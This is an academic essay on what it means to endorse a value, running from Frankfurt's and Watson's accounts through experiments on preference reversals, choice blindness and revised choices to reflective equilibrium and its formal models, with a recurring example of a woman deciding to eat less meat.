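The unwilling addict wants his desire to abstain to determine what he does. We can ask whether he endorses that second-order desire, and if endorsing it takes a third-order desire, we can ask the same about the third, and so on without end. Watson adds that a second-order desire is still a desire, so it is one more desire in the conflict. The addict might not care which of his second-order desires prevails, and being of a higher order doesn't give a desire authority over the others.

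Frankfurt anticipated the regress and replied that when someone commits himself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and no further question arises. Watson called this arbitrary. Adrian Piper points out that nobody can simply decide whether questions remain, because an unresolved matter stays unresolved even if a person firmly refuses to think about it.

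Frankfurt later compared the decision to checking a sum (discussed in further notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, 2009). A man adds up a column of figures, checks the answer and gets the same result. He could go on checking for ever, but stopping isn't arbitrary if he is confident that another check would agree. That is a good answer to Watson's charge, but it changes the theory, which now relies on a person's grounds for confidence instead of the order of their desires.

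In later work Frankfurt appealed to satisfaction, roughly the absence of any wish to change how one is. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, accepts that this stops the regress but denies that it adequately explains what it is to be a person. In his 2004 lectures, published as *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, Frankfurt writes that people can make a desire their own by consenting to it "in weary resignation". An addict too tired to keep fighting his craving after twenty years might consent in this way. He has perhaps accepted the craving as part of himself, but it would be odd to say that he now stands by it. Such acceptance may show which desires belong to a person, but endorsement as most people understand it requires more.

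Watson's own theory avoids the regress in its original form, since a judgment that something is good doesn't need a further judgment to approve it. Ana can doubt any of her values, but only by relying on others she isn't doubting at the time. If she disowned all of them at once, she would have no point of view from which to judge. This explains why her questions have to stop somewhere, though it doesn't show that they have stopped in the right place.

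Bratman accepts Watson's criticism of Frankfurt and tries to explain what gives policies their authority. An intention to do something on Friday refers to the same person who will be there on Friday to do it, and a person's life is unified partly by such connections. If policies help to make her the same person over time, they have a good claim to speak for her. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, replies with the example of an unwilling addict who plans how to get his drug. He might put money aside for it and keep his Thursdays free. His intentions are stable, but they don't speak for him. Bratman could answer that a plan to get the drug is different from a policy of treating the craving as a good reason, and that the addict may well have the opposite policy. That seems correct, but it means that stability alone can't explain why a policy speaks for someone.

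The better case for giving Ana's conclusion more authority than her craving is that she took the craving into account when she reached the conclusion. She thought about how much she likes chicken, as well as about hens and what else she could cook. Her appetite would be there whatever she had concluded. If she really did think about these things, her conclusion has a better claim to represent her whole outlook, though it could still be wrong.

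### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck grew up believing that helping a runaway slave is stealing from the owner, and his conscience torments him until he paddles off to turn Jim in. But when two armed men ask whether the man on the raft is white or black, Huck can't go through with it and tells them the man is white. Afterwards he feels sure he has done wrong. Frankfurt mentions people who intend to be nasty but act out of kindness, and Huck is much like them, except that he thinks the nasty act is his duty. Most readers now think his impulse was far better than the judgment he acted against.

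Watson seems forced to class Huck's kindness with the squash player's rage, as a desire that defeats a person's values. He could reply by comparing Huck to people who learned as children that "divorce is wicked" and still feel guilty about it, even though they no longer see any justification for staying married. Watson denies that they value staying married, because the attitude comes from their upbringing and not from any judgment they now make. Perhaps Huck's belief about runaways is also just a leftover from his upbringing. But Huck still thinks that what he was taught is true, and that he is too wicked to follow it.

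A more general reply is that a theory of endorsement identifies the values a person stands by, and those can be terrible. Frankfurt says that a second-order volition need not express a moral view. On this reply, Huck endorses a bad value and acts on a good one he doesn't endorse, which is not paradoxical. The case refutes only the assumption that acting on an endorsed value is always better than acting against it.

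Korsgaard can't set the case aside so easily, because she thinks endorsement is what turns a desire into a reason. She could say that Huck hasn't reflected enough, since he has never asked whether he could will a law that lets some people own others. He might well have changed his mind if he had. But that concerns what Huck would endorse if he reflected more, and on the raft he hasn't endorsed helping Jim.

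Later in the novel, Huck writes a letter to tell Jim's owner where Jim is. Then he remembers their time on the river and how kind Jim has been to him, decides he will go to hell, and tears the letter up. He still believes that helping Jim is wrong, so on Watson's account he still doesn't value it. But he has considered the question and made up his mind to help Jim from then on. Bratman could call that a policy, and Frankfurt could call it wholehearted. It would be strange to deny that Huck now endorses helping Jim, so this scene counts against the view that endorsing something always involves judging it good.

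### How to tell what someone endorses

The obvious way to find out whether a person endorses a value is to ask them, but the answer may depend on when we ask. Watson observes that a desire can affect a person's judgment while it lasts. When Ana is hungry, she might say that one chicken makes no difference, even though she rejects that thought before she gets hungry and after she has eaten. It would be better to ask her after dinner, when hunger is no longer affecting her judgment.

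People can also be sincere about what they want and act against it for years. Flanagan, in *What Is It Like to Be an Addict*, recalls telling himself, his loved ones and mental health professionals that he wanted not to use, and then using again and again. Some people would doubt such statements. The philosopher Stephen Kershnar, in a comment on the University at Buffalo's *Savulescu and Foddy* (2020), sets out Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu's view that addictive desires are just strong, regular appetites, and that we don't know whether an addict values anything more than satisfying them. Whatever an addict values, he has a motive to disown the drug when he talks to his family, but there is less reason to doubt him when he says the same thing to himself.

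Regret is harder to fake, but it is imperfect evidence of what a person endorses. Watson expects someone whose desire has temporarily swayed her judgment to regret it once she is calm and to be on her guard next time. But guilt can come from values that a person has abandoned, as it does for people who no longer believe that divorce is wicked. Huck feels guilty after saving Jim, and an observer who relied on his guilt would conclude that he should have handed Jim over. Ana may also regret buying a chicken only because it was overpriced, whatever she thinks about meat. A lack of regret doesn't prove much either, since people get used to their lapses.

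Precommitment means taking steps now to restrict what one can do later. If Ana orders a week's vegetarian meals in advance so that she won't have to pass the meat counter, she gives up some later choice to help herself act on her conclusion. That is better evidence of what she endorses than a remark to a neighbour, but it may show less than it seems to. Frankfurt's doctor, who wants to crave the drug but not to take it, might arrange things so that he couldn't get it if the craving came. His precaution shows that he is against taking the drug, but an observer could easily infer, wrongly, that he is also against wanting it. People also bind themselves out of fear or shame. The man who thinks his desires are the devil's work might lock himself in his room every night for reasons he might reject after an hour's calm thought.

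Endorsement should also last for some time. *The Politics of the Self* (Lenman 2009) quotes the philosopher C. I. Lewis, who described consistency as not accepting now "what we shall later be unwilling to adhere to". Frankfurt makes persistence part of caring. Someone who idly wants to flick away a crumb wouldn't mind if the desire vanished, but someone who cares about a thing wants to go on wanting it, and feels that she has lapsed if she neglects it. But an observer can't tell caring from habit just by seeing that a pattern lasts, since the planning addict's pattern lasts too. A change of mind also doesn't always show that endorsement was missing. If Ana drops her conclusion next year because she has learned something about hens, she may have endorsed it fully until then.

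These signs are most useful when they agree and have different weaknesses. If Ana gives the same answer whether or not she is hungry, regrets her lapses for the reasons she gives, and goes to some trouble to avoid the next one, it is hard to explain all of this as a pose.

### Has Ana endorsed eating less meat?

Suppose that Ana would calmly defend her conclusion that she should eat less meat, that it sometimes leads her to buy lentils, and that she shrugs off the weeks when it doesn't. On Watson's account, eating less meat is one of her values. On Frankfurt's original account, that depends on whether she wants her desire to eat less meat to determine what she buys. She might think it better to buy lentils without much caring whether she does. On his later account, her shrug may mean that she has also accepted her taste for chicken, in which case both desires are fully hers.

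Bratman would ask whether Ana has made her conclusion into a policy, so that she gives hens some weight when she plans the week's meals. Korsgaard would ask whether Ana can step back from her appetite and still endorse treating it as a reason to buy the chicken. On Lewis's definition, she values eating less meat if she desires to desire it, even in a week when lentils don't appeal to her. These accounts would probably agree about Ana if she were wholehearted, but she is half-hearted, so "Ana endorses eating less meat" could be true on some of them and false on others.

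These are all questions about Ana as she is. In a footnote to his lectures, Frankfurt leaves open whether the things that matter to a person include what she would care about if she were properly acquainted with it. He adds that this, too, would be a question of fact. That fact is different from what she has actually concluded. Ana reached her conclusion at some point in her life, for reasons she could give, and she can withdraw it. Perhaps a week on a poultry farm would persuade her to give up meat altogether. If so, that is already true of her, although she hasn't spent the week there. She has decided only to eat less meat, so that is the decision she goes back on when she buys a chicken.

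## What happens when people reconsider their choices and judgments?

Philosophers who write about endorsement rely mostly on imagined people. Since about 1970, psychologists and economists have tested real people by asking them the same question in two ways, or by showing them that their answers conflict, and recording what they do. People often correct a choice once they see that it breaks a principle they accept. But they also knowingly keep such choices, and they sometimes defend opinions they never held.

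### Is there a settled preference to find?

For *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (1971), the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with almost the same average payoff. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. They first asked each person which bet she would rather play. Later they showed her the bets one at a time and asked for the lowest price she would accept for each. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

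Suppose Ben would rather play the safe bet, but says he would sell it for $4 and the long shot for $6. If he means this, a dealer can sell him the long shot for $5.90, let him swap it for the safe bet, and buy that back for $4.10. Ben is then $1.80 poorer and has no bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals in a Las Vegas casino, where people gambled with their own money. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding in 1979 but replicated it instead.

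The usual explanation is that people asked to price a bet start from the amount they could win, because a price is also an amount of money, and don't adjust it enough for the risk of losing. When they choose between bets, they pay more attention to the chances. Neither question is obviously the better way to find out what Ben prefers. Many psychologists concluded that in such cases people have no ready-made preference to report and construct one when asked. Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler illustrated the idea with three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third, who represents this view of preferences, says they are nothing until he calls them.

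Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't identify what a person wants from their behaviour alone, even if there is a fact about it. If the third umpire is right about Ben, his case is worse, because there may be no fact about which bet he prefers until somebody asks him.

Still, Ben has plenty of settled preferences. He would rather win $16 than $4, and he would rather have a better chance of winning, however the question is worded. But he has no fixed rate for trading a larger prize against a better chance. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, similarly describe people as turning latent values into concrete preferences when they face new situations. Ana may be quite sure that a hen's suffering matters but have no settled view about how many roast dinners she would give up to prevent it.

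Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues at Lund University tested whether people recognise their own choices. In 2005 they showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but on some trials used a conjuring trick to hand over the other one. People noticed at most about a quarter of these swaps. Many explained a choice they hadn't made, including a man who said he liked earrings although the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

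Few people care much which of two strangers is more attractive, so in 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tested moral opinions instead. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with twelve statements, some about general principles and others about current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email. When participants turned the page, a hidden patch of glue pulled away two of the statements and exposed versions with the opposite meaning. The ratings stayed the same, so participants now appeared to have expressed the opposite views. The experimenters then asked them to read out some of their answers and explain them. 69 per cent of participants accepted at least one of the two reversed statements, and 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of a view they had just given.

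Some of them may have misread the sheet, or gone along with it to avoid an awkward conversation. That probably doesn't explain every case, because in a 2018 study of political attitudes by Strandberg and colleagues, people who had accepted a false answer as their own still leaned towards it a week later. However, nearly a third of the people in the park caught both changes, and many of the others caught one. Most had probably never thought about some of the statements before, so by the definition used here they had stated values on those subjects but no endorsed ones. The study is mainly evidence against treating a fluent defence as proof of endorsement. If Ana gives good reasons for eating less meat, they may not be the reasons that persuaded her, and she may not even have had a view before someone asked.

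### When a choice breaks a principle

A different group of experiments starts with people who have made a definite choice and shows them a principle that it breaks. The most famous case involves Leonard Savage, the statistician who set out the standard axioms for rational choice under uncertainty. In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais gave him two problems much like these, in which somebody draws one of a hundred numbered tickets:

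| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A over B, because A guarantees a fortune, and D over C, because the chances are almost equal and D's prize is much bigger. Savage did too. But this pair of choices violates his own sure-thing principle, that people should ignore any tickets on which both options pay the same. A and B pay the same on tickets 12–100, and so do C and D. Without that column, the two problems are identical, so anyone who picks A should also pick C. Savage thought it over, switched to C, and wrote that he had corrected an error. Allais thought the original answers were reasonable, since drawing ticket 1 is much worse for someone who has turned down a guaranteed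 million.

In 1974 Slovic and Tversky tested which of them ordinary people would side with. They gave 29 students a version of the problems, with imaginary money, and then showed each student an argument against his or her choices. The most common pattern of choices broke the principle both before and after the students saw the arguments. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) points out that two larger experiments have since replicated this result.

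In one of those experiments, 147 people chose for real money. Sixty violated the sure-thing principle at first, and 61 did after reading the arguments. But many people switched, with 32 of the original 60 coming to follow the principle and 33 of the other 87 abandoning it. Reconsidering also replaced violations that had no reason behind them with ones that did. Before people read the arguments, Allais's pattern (A and D) was about as common as the opposite one (B and C), which nobody has tried to justify. Afterwards, 50 people chose Allais's pattern and only 11 the opposite.

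The economists Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, got a result much closer to Savage's own experience. They asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, about six rules before showing them any particular choice. They explained each rule with coloured circles in place of lotteries. One rule was that if you would pick an option from a menu of three, you should still pick it when one of the others is taken away. Carla breaks this rule when she orders chicken from the full menu but lentils when there is no fish. Participants who accepted a rule agreed to let it make a choice for them, with money at stake. About 85 per cent accepted each rule. Only about 10 per cent accepted a rule's opposite, which Nielsen and Rehbeck included to catch people who would agree to anything.

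The same people then chose between lotteries designed to get them to break the rules. Those who had accepted a rule broke it in 30 per cent of cases, and those who hadn't in 24 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and the choices they had made. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 per cent of the 468 conflicts and dropped the rule in only 13 per cent.

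Nielsen and Rehbeck infer that the changed choices had been mistakes by the subjects' own standards. Much of the evidence supports this, but some of it fits less well. People left 37 per cent of the conflicts unresolved, perhaps partly because they were tired. The few who had accepted an absurd opposite rule changed their choices to fit it in 20 per cent of conflicts, which suggests that some people will follow whatever rule is on the screen. One participant said that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make, and switched them all back. The rule may have created a preference where that person had none, instead of correcting an existing one.

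The result is also weak for independence, a rule closely related to Savage's principle. Subjects changed their choices to fit it in only 34 per cent of conflicts. In a follow-up with 500 people online, the figure was 31 per cent for both independence and the opposite rule. People who did badly on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to side with independence as to drop it, while those who did well split about evenly. We would expect the opposite pattern if siding with independence were simply what careful thinkers do.

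Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data, weighting each person equally for each rule, however many times she had broken it. They found that people corrected violations of a sensible rule significantly more often than violations of its opposite for only two of the six rules: the one that Carla breaks and transitivity, which forbids preferences that go round in a circle. This comparison may understate people's support for some of the other rules. When people's choices conflicted with one very simple rule about choosing consistently, they changed their choices 79 per cent of the time, but so few had accepted the opposite rule that there was almost nothing to compare.

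They then ran a new online experiment with 451 people on the rule that Carla breaks. The difference was still there but much smaller. On average, people corrected 21 per cent of their violations of the rule and 7 per cent of their violations of its opposite, compared with about 71 and 17 per cent in the original laboratory data. More worryingly, 51 per cent had accepted the opposite rule, so it is hard to believe that everyone who accepted the sensible one had understood it.

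### Why the experiments disagree

In Nielsen and Rehbeck's design, people commit to a rule in the abstract, before they know what they will have to give up to follow it. It is easy to agree that animals shouldn't suffer needlessly before considering whether that means giving up meat. Slovic and Tversky's students were shown the principle in the context of a problem they had already thought about, and those who had followed it read an argument for violating it.

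Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the absurd rules had also made the sensible ones look better. When they left the absurd rules out, acceptance of the four rules they tested ranged from about 40 to above 80 per cent. They showed the lotteries in a grid, much like the table above, so that people could see what each option would pay on the same ticket. In one pair, the option that is slightly better on paper pays nothing on a fifth of the tickets, while the other pays €30 on those same tickets. Someone who expects to regret missing the €30 if one of those tickets comes up has a reason to take the worse option.

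Herweg and colleagues also let everyone revise everything, including people who had rejected a rule at the start. If a person broke a rule, then changed her choices to fit it and ended up accepting it, they counted the violation as a mistake. If she kept breaking the rule and ended up rejecting it, they counted the violation as intentional. Of the violations that fitted either description, about 70 per cent were intentional. They could classify only about half of their subjects. Of those, 52 per cent had intentionally broken at least one rule, 24 per cent had broken rules only by mistake, and 24 per cent had never broken any.

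Regret also mattered in another experiment, in which the economists Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments. They presented the same investments in several ways, showed the students where their answers differed, and asked whether they wanted to change them. They never stated an axiom as a general rule, so students couldn't simply follow it. On average, the revised choices were more consistent with almost all of the standard axioms, and the exception involved regret.

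People therefore seem to treat breaking a principle as a mistake when they see no point in breaking it, and to stand by their choice when they do see a point. This fits the view of Savage's critics better than Savage's own, though it is also good evidence that many ordinary inconsistencies are slips. More generally, someone who accepts a principle hasn't necessarily endorsed what it implies. We learn more about her endorsed values by showing her the principle alongside the choice that conflicts with it and seeing which she gives up, since some people give up the principle and others the choice.

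Nielsen and Rehbeck trust people's revised choices more than their original ones because people make the revised choices with strictly more information. Revisions are a sensible way to detect slips but a much weaker guide to idealised values, since the extra information amounts to one conflict and a few minutes to think about it. Among the 147 people who read arguments about the sure-thing principle, some moved towards it and others away from it, and the experiment doesn't show which of them were getting closer to what they would think after a year.

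### Do people act on what they conclude?

All of these people revised an answer on paper or a screen. Ana has to change what she does every week at the meat counter, and there is evidence about this kind of change in both experts and beginners.

In a survey of professors in five American states, published in 2014, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared ethicists with other philosophers and with professors in other fields. Sixty per cent of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19 per cent of the professors outside philosophy. But 37 per cent of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, almost the same as the 38 per cent for all the professors together. Schwitzgebel and Rust also sent the professors emails that appeared to come from students, and the ethicists were no more likely than the others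 to reply.

Schwitzgebel's explanation is that most people aim to be about as good as those around them, so an ethicist who discovers that eating meat is wrong may conclude that she and her friends are all a bit worse than they had thought. But the survey compares different people, so it can't show what studying ethics does to anyone, and ethicists might have eaten more meat if they had never studied it. Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and again found that ethicists behaved no better on most issues. Vegetarianism was an exception, since ethicists held stricter views about meat and reported eating less of it.

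In 2020, Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer published a better test, in which they assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read an article, could watch a video, and met for a 50-minute discussion. The researchers then obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students, so they didn't have to rely on what students said they ate. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the group that had studied meat, and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group. In a questionnaire, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group.

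This is the clearest evidence in the section that thinking about a moral question can change conduct. The effect was modest, but the students had received only a modest amount of teaching. A second study by the same team found a similar fall in meat's share of purchases, from 30 to 23 per cent, among students who attended discussions about meat. It is still unclear what caused the change. A student might have followed the argument, learned an unpleasant fact about farms, or noticed that her classmates disapproved, and only the first is much like reflection.

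The receipts are also a poor guide to what the students would choose if fully informed. The meat group read an article in favour of vegetarianism, and an equally good article against it might have moved some of them back. The study supports a more limited claim, that if someone like Ana reaches a conclusion about meat and discusses it with others, her shopping will probably change a little. An observer who sees her buy chicken the following week shouldn't assume that she didn't mean what she concluded.

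### Changes of mind and noise

Someone who gives a different answer on a different day may have reconsidered or may just be tired. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, presented at an AI conference in 2026, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues tried to tell these apart. They asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including the years of life each patient would gain, the number of children who depended on them, and how much they used to drink. Each session had 60 comparisons, and the same six came up twice in every session, with the details reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions within two weeks.

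On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated comparison between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when nearly every feature favoured one patient, and less so when the features favoured different patients, when they took more features into account, and when they spent longer deciding. We would expect this if people have firm views about each feature but construct the balance between them as they go, as Ben does with his bets.

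Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, to estimate how much weight that person gave each feature. The largest group, of 153 people, gave unstable answers and changed their weights considerably between sessions. Another 147 were stable in both respects, and they tended to rely more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have been working out what they really cared about, or getting bored and looking for a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues accept that their data can't show which, and they recommend asking people for their reasons as well as their choices. They care about this because developers train AI systems on such choices. For the least stable group, a system trained on one session generally got worse at predicting their answers over time.

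Blair and colleagues did ask for reasons. They built a program that uses a language model to help people work out what they mean by a value. In their main study, 21 students watched a simulated farmer picking apples among neighbours who had their own orchards, and judged whether its behaviour was respectful. The program showed each student a few examples and asked for comments. It then suggested features the student seemed to be relying on, and others to consider, and asked whether they mattered. Another nine people did the same for dilemmas about self-driving cars. Each person then judged 50 new cases alone. A model given the whole conversation predicted these judgments 9 to 12 per cent more accurately than one given only the person's comments on the examples.

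The conversations clearly contained useful information about what these people would later say. But everyone judged the 50 cases after the conversation, so the program may have predicted their views well partly because it had helped to form them. A student who had never thought about who owned the apples might start to care about it once the program brought it up. She could then sincerely endorse the view that ownership matters. It is harder to say whether she would also hold that view under ideal conditions, because someone would first have to decide whether those conditions include a conversation that raises new considerations or exclude it as an unwanted influence.

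## How does reflective equilibrium work, and what does it justify?

In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people who saw that one of their choices conflicted with a rule they accepted could change either one. Reflective equilibrium similarly lets people revise either their moral judgments or their principles when the two conflict. Most moral philosophers work roughly this way, whether or not they use the name, but they disagree about what the method justifies.

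### From logic to ethics

The idea comes from the philosophy of logic. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman asked how we can justify the rules we use to predict the future from the past. He answered that we justify a rule by showing that it fits the particular inferences we accept, and justify an inference by showing that it fits the rules we accept. This is circular, but Goodman thought that was harmless because we use each to correct the other.

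Suppose Ben sees a coin land heads five times and infers that tails is due. He also accepts that a coin's past tosses don't affect the next one. He will probably give up the inference and keep the rule, because the rule accounts for many other inferences he trusts. In an earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Norman Daniels reports the objection that Goodman gave too much weight to how people actually reason, since many people make this mistake. A gambler who trusted his hunch more than the rule could resolve the conflict by dropping the rule.

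John Rawls developed a similar idea in ethics. In 1951 he proposed testing moral principles against the considered judgments of competent people, and in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he gave the method its name. Knight explains in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that ethics might need this method because nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so any justification has to appeal to human judgment at some point.

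Rawls used the method to build his theory of justice. He imagined people agreeing on principles without knowing their place in society, and argued that they would choose equal basic liberties and equality of opportunity, and would allow only those inequalities that help the worst off. If their principles clashed with our considered judgments about justice, we were to change the conditions of the imagined agreement and try again. Critics such as R. M. Hare thought this rigged the agreement to produce the answers Rawls already believed. A defender can reply that we must have independent reasons to think the conditions fair, and in 1979 Daniels made a requirement of this kind part of the method.

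### The steps

Ana would start by collecting her considered judgments. Rawls includes only judgments she makes without hesitation, when she is calm and informed, wants to get the matter right, and doesn't stand to gain from a particular answer. What she thinks about chicken when she is hungry probably doesn't count. Considered judgments can be as specific as "that farm is cruel" or as general as "suffering is bad".

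Next she looks for principles that would account for these judgments. Suppose she tries the principle that it is wrong to eat any animal that can suffer, then realises that it may forbid her grandmother's fish stew, which has never seemed wrong to her. She can narrow the principle or change her mind about the stew. Either revision may produce a new conflict, so she keeps checking and revising until there is nothing she wants to change. As Daniels describes the method, her beliefs must be consistent, and some must also support or explain others.

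An equilibrium is narrow if a person has only matched principles to her initial judgments and corrected a few irregularities. Even this can change her views in unexpected ways. Daniels observes that many people start out thinking that rationing medical care by age is as bad as rationing it by race. They then notice that people age but don't change race, so a health service that treats the old and the young differently throughout everyone's life needn't treat any person worse than another. Some people conclude that rationing by age is sometimes acceptable.

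To reach a wide equilibrium, Ana would also have to consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and relevant theories from psychology, biology and economics. Daniels adds that these background theories must have some support independent of the moral judgments they are used to defend. Suppose Ana defends her principle by saying that hens suffer terribly, but believes this only because eating them seems wrong to her. Her belief about suffering then adds no support to her judgment that eating hens is wrong, but it would if she based it on how injured hens behave.

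Ideally, a person would consider every plausible principle and every relevant argument. Rawls doubted that anyone could do this, so he compared his theory with only a few familiar rival theories.

### The drowning child

In 1972 Peter Singer, who later helped run the student meat study, asked readers to imagine walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Nearly everyone agrees that they should wade in, even though it would ruin their clothes. Singer argued that well-off people who buy things they don't need, when the money could go to famine relief, are in much the same position as the person at the pond.

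Suppose Ben passes a child drowning in a pond, and saving the child would ruin his new suit, which cost as much as a charity needs to save a child's life. He judges that letting the child drown to protect the suit would be wrong, that buying the suit instead of donating the money wasn't wrong, and that the two cases don't differ morally. He can't consistently keep all three judgments, because if the cases don't differ morally, then either both acts are wrong or neither is.

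| Ben's judgment | Confidence at first | Confidence later | If he gives it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting the child drown to save the suit is wrong | 99% | 99% | He may let the child drown, and may buy the suit |
| Buying the suit instead of donating is permissible | 80% | 80% | He must save the child, and should have donated |
| The two cases don't differ morally | 70% | 90% | He must save the child but may buy the suit, because the cases differ somehow |

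Dropping any one of the three judgments leaves two that are consistent. If we read Ben's confidence levels as probabilities, they should add up to no more than 200 per cent, because at most two of the judgments can be true. At first they add up to 249, so he has to lower them by at least 49 points in total. Logic doesn't determine which ones he should lower.

A simple policy is to give up whichever judgment he trusts least. At first he least trusts the judgment that the cases don't differ, so he keeps the other two and looks for a principle that explains the difference. He tries "people must rescue only those who are nearby". To test it, he imagines watching a child drown in a distant pond on a screen. For the price of his suit, he could send a drone to pull the child out. Refusing still seems wrong to him. Perhaps the difference is that many other people could donate. But if a dozen people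 stood around the pond doing nothing, he would still think he had to wade in.

After these failures, Ben is 90 per cent confident that the cases don't differ. He now trusts his judgment about buying the suit least, so he gives it up and concludes that he should have donated. His judgments conflict in the same way as before, and only his confidence in one of them has changed.

Someone else might be 95 per cent sure that people may spend their money as they like. After the same thought experiments, he would still believe that the cases differ. He would be consistent, but he wouldn't have reached an equilibrium in Daniels's sense until he could explain the difference. A person who was surer of his right to keep his suit than of anything else could decide that he may let the child drown.

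Ben hasn't finished either. He now accepts something like Singer's principle, that people should prevent very bad things when they can do so without giving up anything morally important. But the principle applies to every future pay packet too. If he is very sure that it is permissible to pay for his daughter's piano lessons, he might weaken the principle so that it requires him to give a substantial share of his income and no more.

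In a wide equilibrium, Ben would also ask where his reactions come from. In 2005 Singer argued that people's reluctance to push a man off a bridge to save five others is an evolved response to a kind of violence that was possible a million years ago, and that this has no moral significance. Ben's reaction to a child in front of him may have a similar origin. That could make him doubt that he has to rescue the child, or doubt his indifference towards children he can't see, but he can't tell from the evolutionary explanation which reaction to distrust.

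### A formal model

Philosophers have often complained that "coherence" and "equilibrium" are only metaphors. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, replaced them with definitions that a computer can apply. They represent a topic as a list of sentences and their negations, together with the arguments that connect them. An imaginary thinker accepts some of these sentences, which are her commitments. She also has a theory, which is a consistent set of principles taken from the same list. Her position gets three scores, each with a maximum of 1:

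- Account measures how closely the consequences of her theory match her current commitments.
- Systematicity is higher when she has few principles with many consequences.
- Faithfulness measures how far she has kept her original commitments. She loses nothing by adding new ones.

The overall score is a weighted average:

Z = α₁ × account + α₂ × systematicity + α₃ × faithfulness

The weights α₁, α₂ and α₃ add up to 1. Each of the three scores is 1 minus the square of a penalty, so each further failure lowers the score by more than the one before. If a topic has seven sentences and the theory fails to cover one commitment but otherwise matches perfectly, the account score is 1 − (1/7)², or about 0.98. With two such failures it is about 0.92.

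The thinker chooses the theory that gives the highest overall score with her current commitments. She then chooses the commitments that score highest with that theory, and repeats both steps until neither the theory nor the commitments change. Beisbart and colleagues prove that this process always ends, because no step lowers the score and there are only finitely many combinations of theory and commitments. She is in full equilibrium if no other combination would score higher and her theory's consequences are exactly her commitments.

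In one of their examples, the thinker starts with five commitments that don't contradict each other. One principle entails three of them and contradicts a fourth. A rival principle entails a different three and contradicts one of the other two, and she can't accept both principles. They score equally well, so the program picks one at random. She gives up the commitment that her principle contradicts, and at first keeps the fifth as a second principle. But a theory with one principle is simpler, so she drops the second principle and then the commitment itself.

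That last step is worrying if we want to apply the model to values. The thinker gave up a commitment that conflicted with nothing, just because it didn't fit her theory. Ana would have a poor reason to abandon her fondness for her grandmother's stew if the reason were only that it had nothing to do with her principles. The result depends on the weights, which in this example were 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and only 0.10 for faithfulness.

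With the same weights, Beisbart and colleagues ran the process from 500 random starting points. Of these runs, 95 per cent ended at a position with the highest possible score, and three quarters of those were full equilibria. The model covers only narrow equilibrium, though background theories could determine which arguments count as valid. It also treats all commitments as equally firm, so it can't represent the difference between Ben's 99 per cent and his 70, although the team think this would be easy to add.

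### Does everyone end up in the same place?

Rawls accepted that even one person might not have a unique equilibrium. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, used the model to run simulations from 26,000 starting points. Of these, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and 77 per cent of those led to only one. From the remaining 23 per cent, the same thinker could reach different equilibria, depending on random choices between equally good revisions. Freivogel also compared pairs of thinkers who had different starting points on the same topic and who each reached a single full equilibrium. Of these 2,444 pairs, 648 (27 per cent) reached the same one.

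Reflection brought the thinkers closer together. Only 7 per cent of the paired starting positions were compatible, compared with 31 per cent of the paired equilibria. Part of the increase probably came from thinkers removing their own contradictions, since a position that contradicts itself isn't compatible with anything.

Some critics fear that a person could justify anything through reflective equilibrium. Freivogel tested this by running the model from every possible starting point on each of 30 topics. Each topic had 2,186 starting points but typically only about 22 different full equilibria. But on every topic, each sentence belonged to at least one equilibrium and its negation to another. The process therefore ruled out most combinations of views, but it didn't rule out any single view for everyone.

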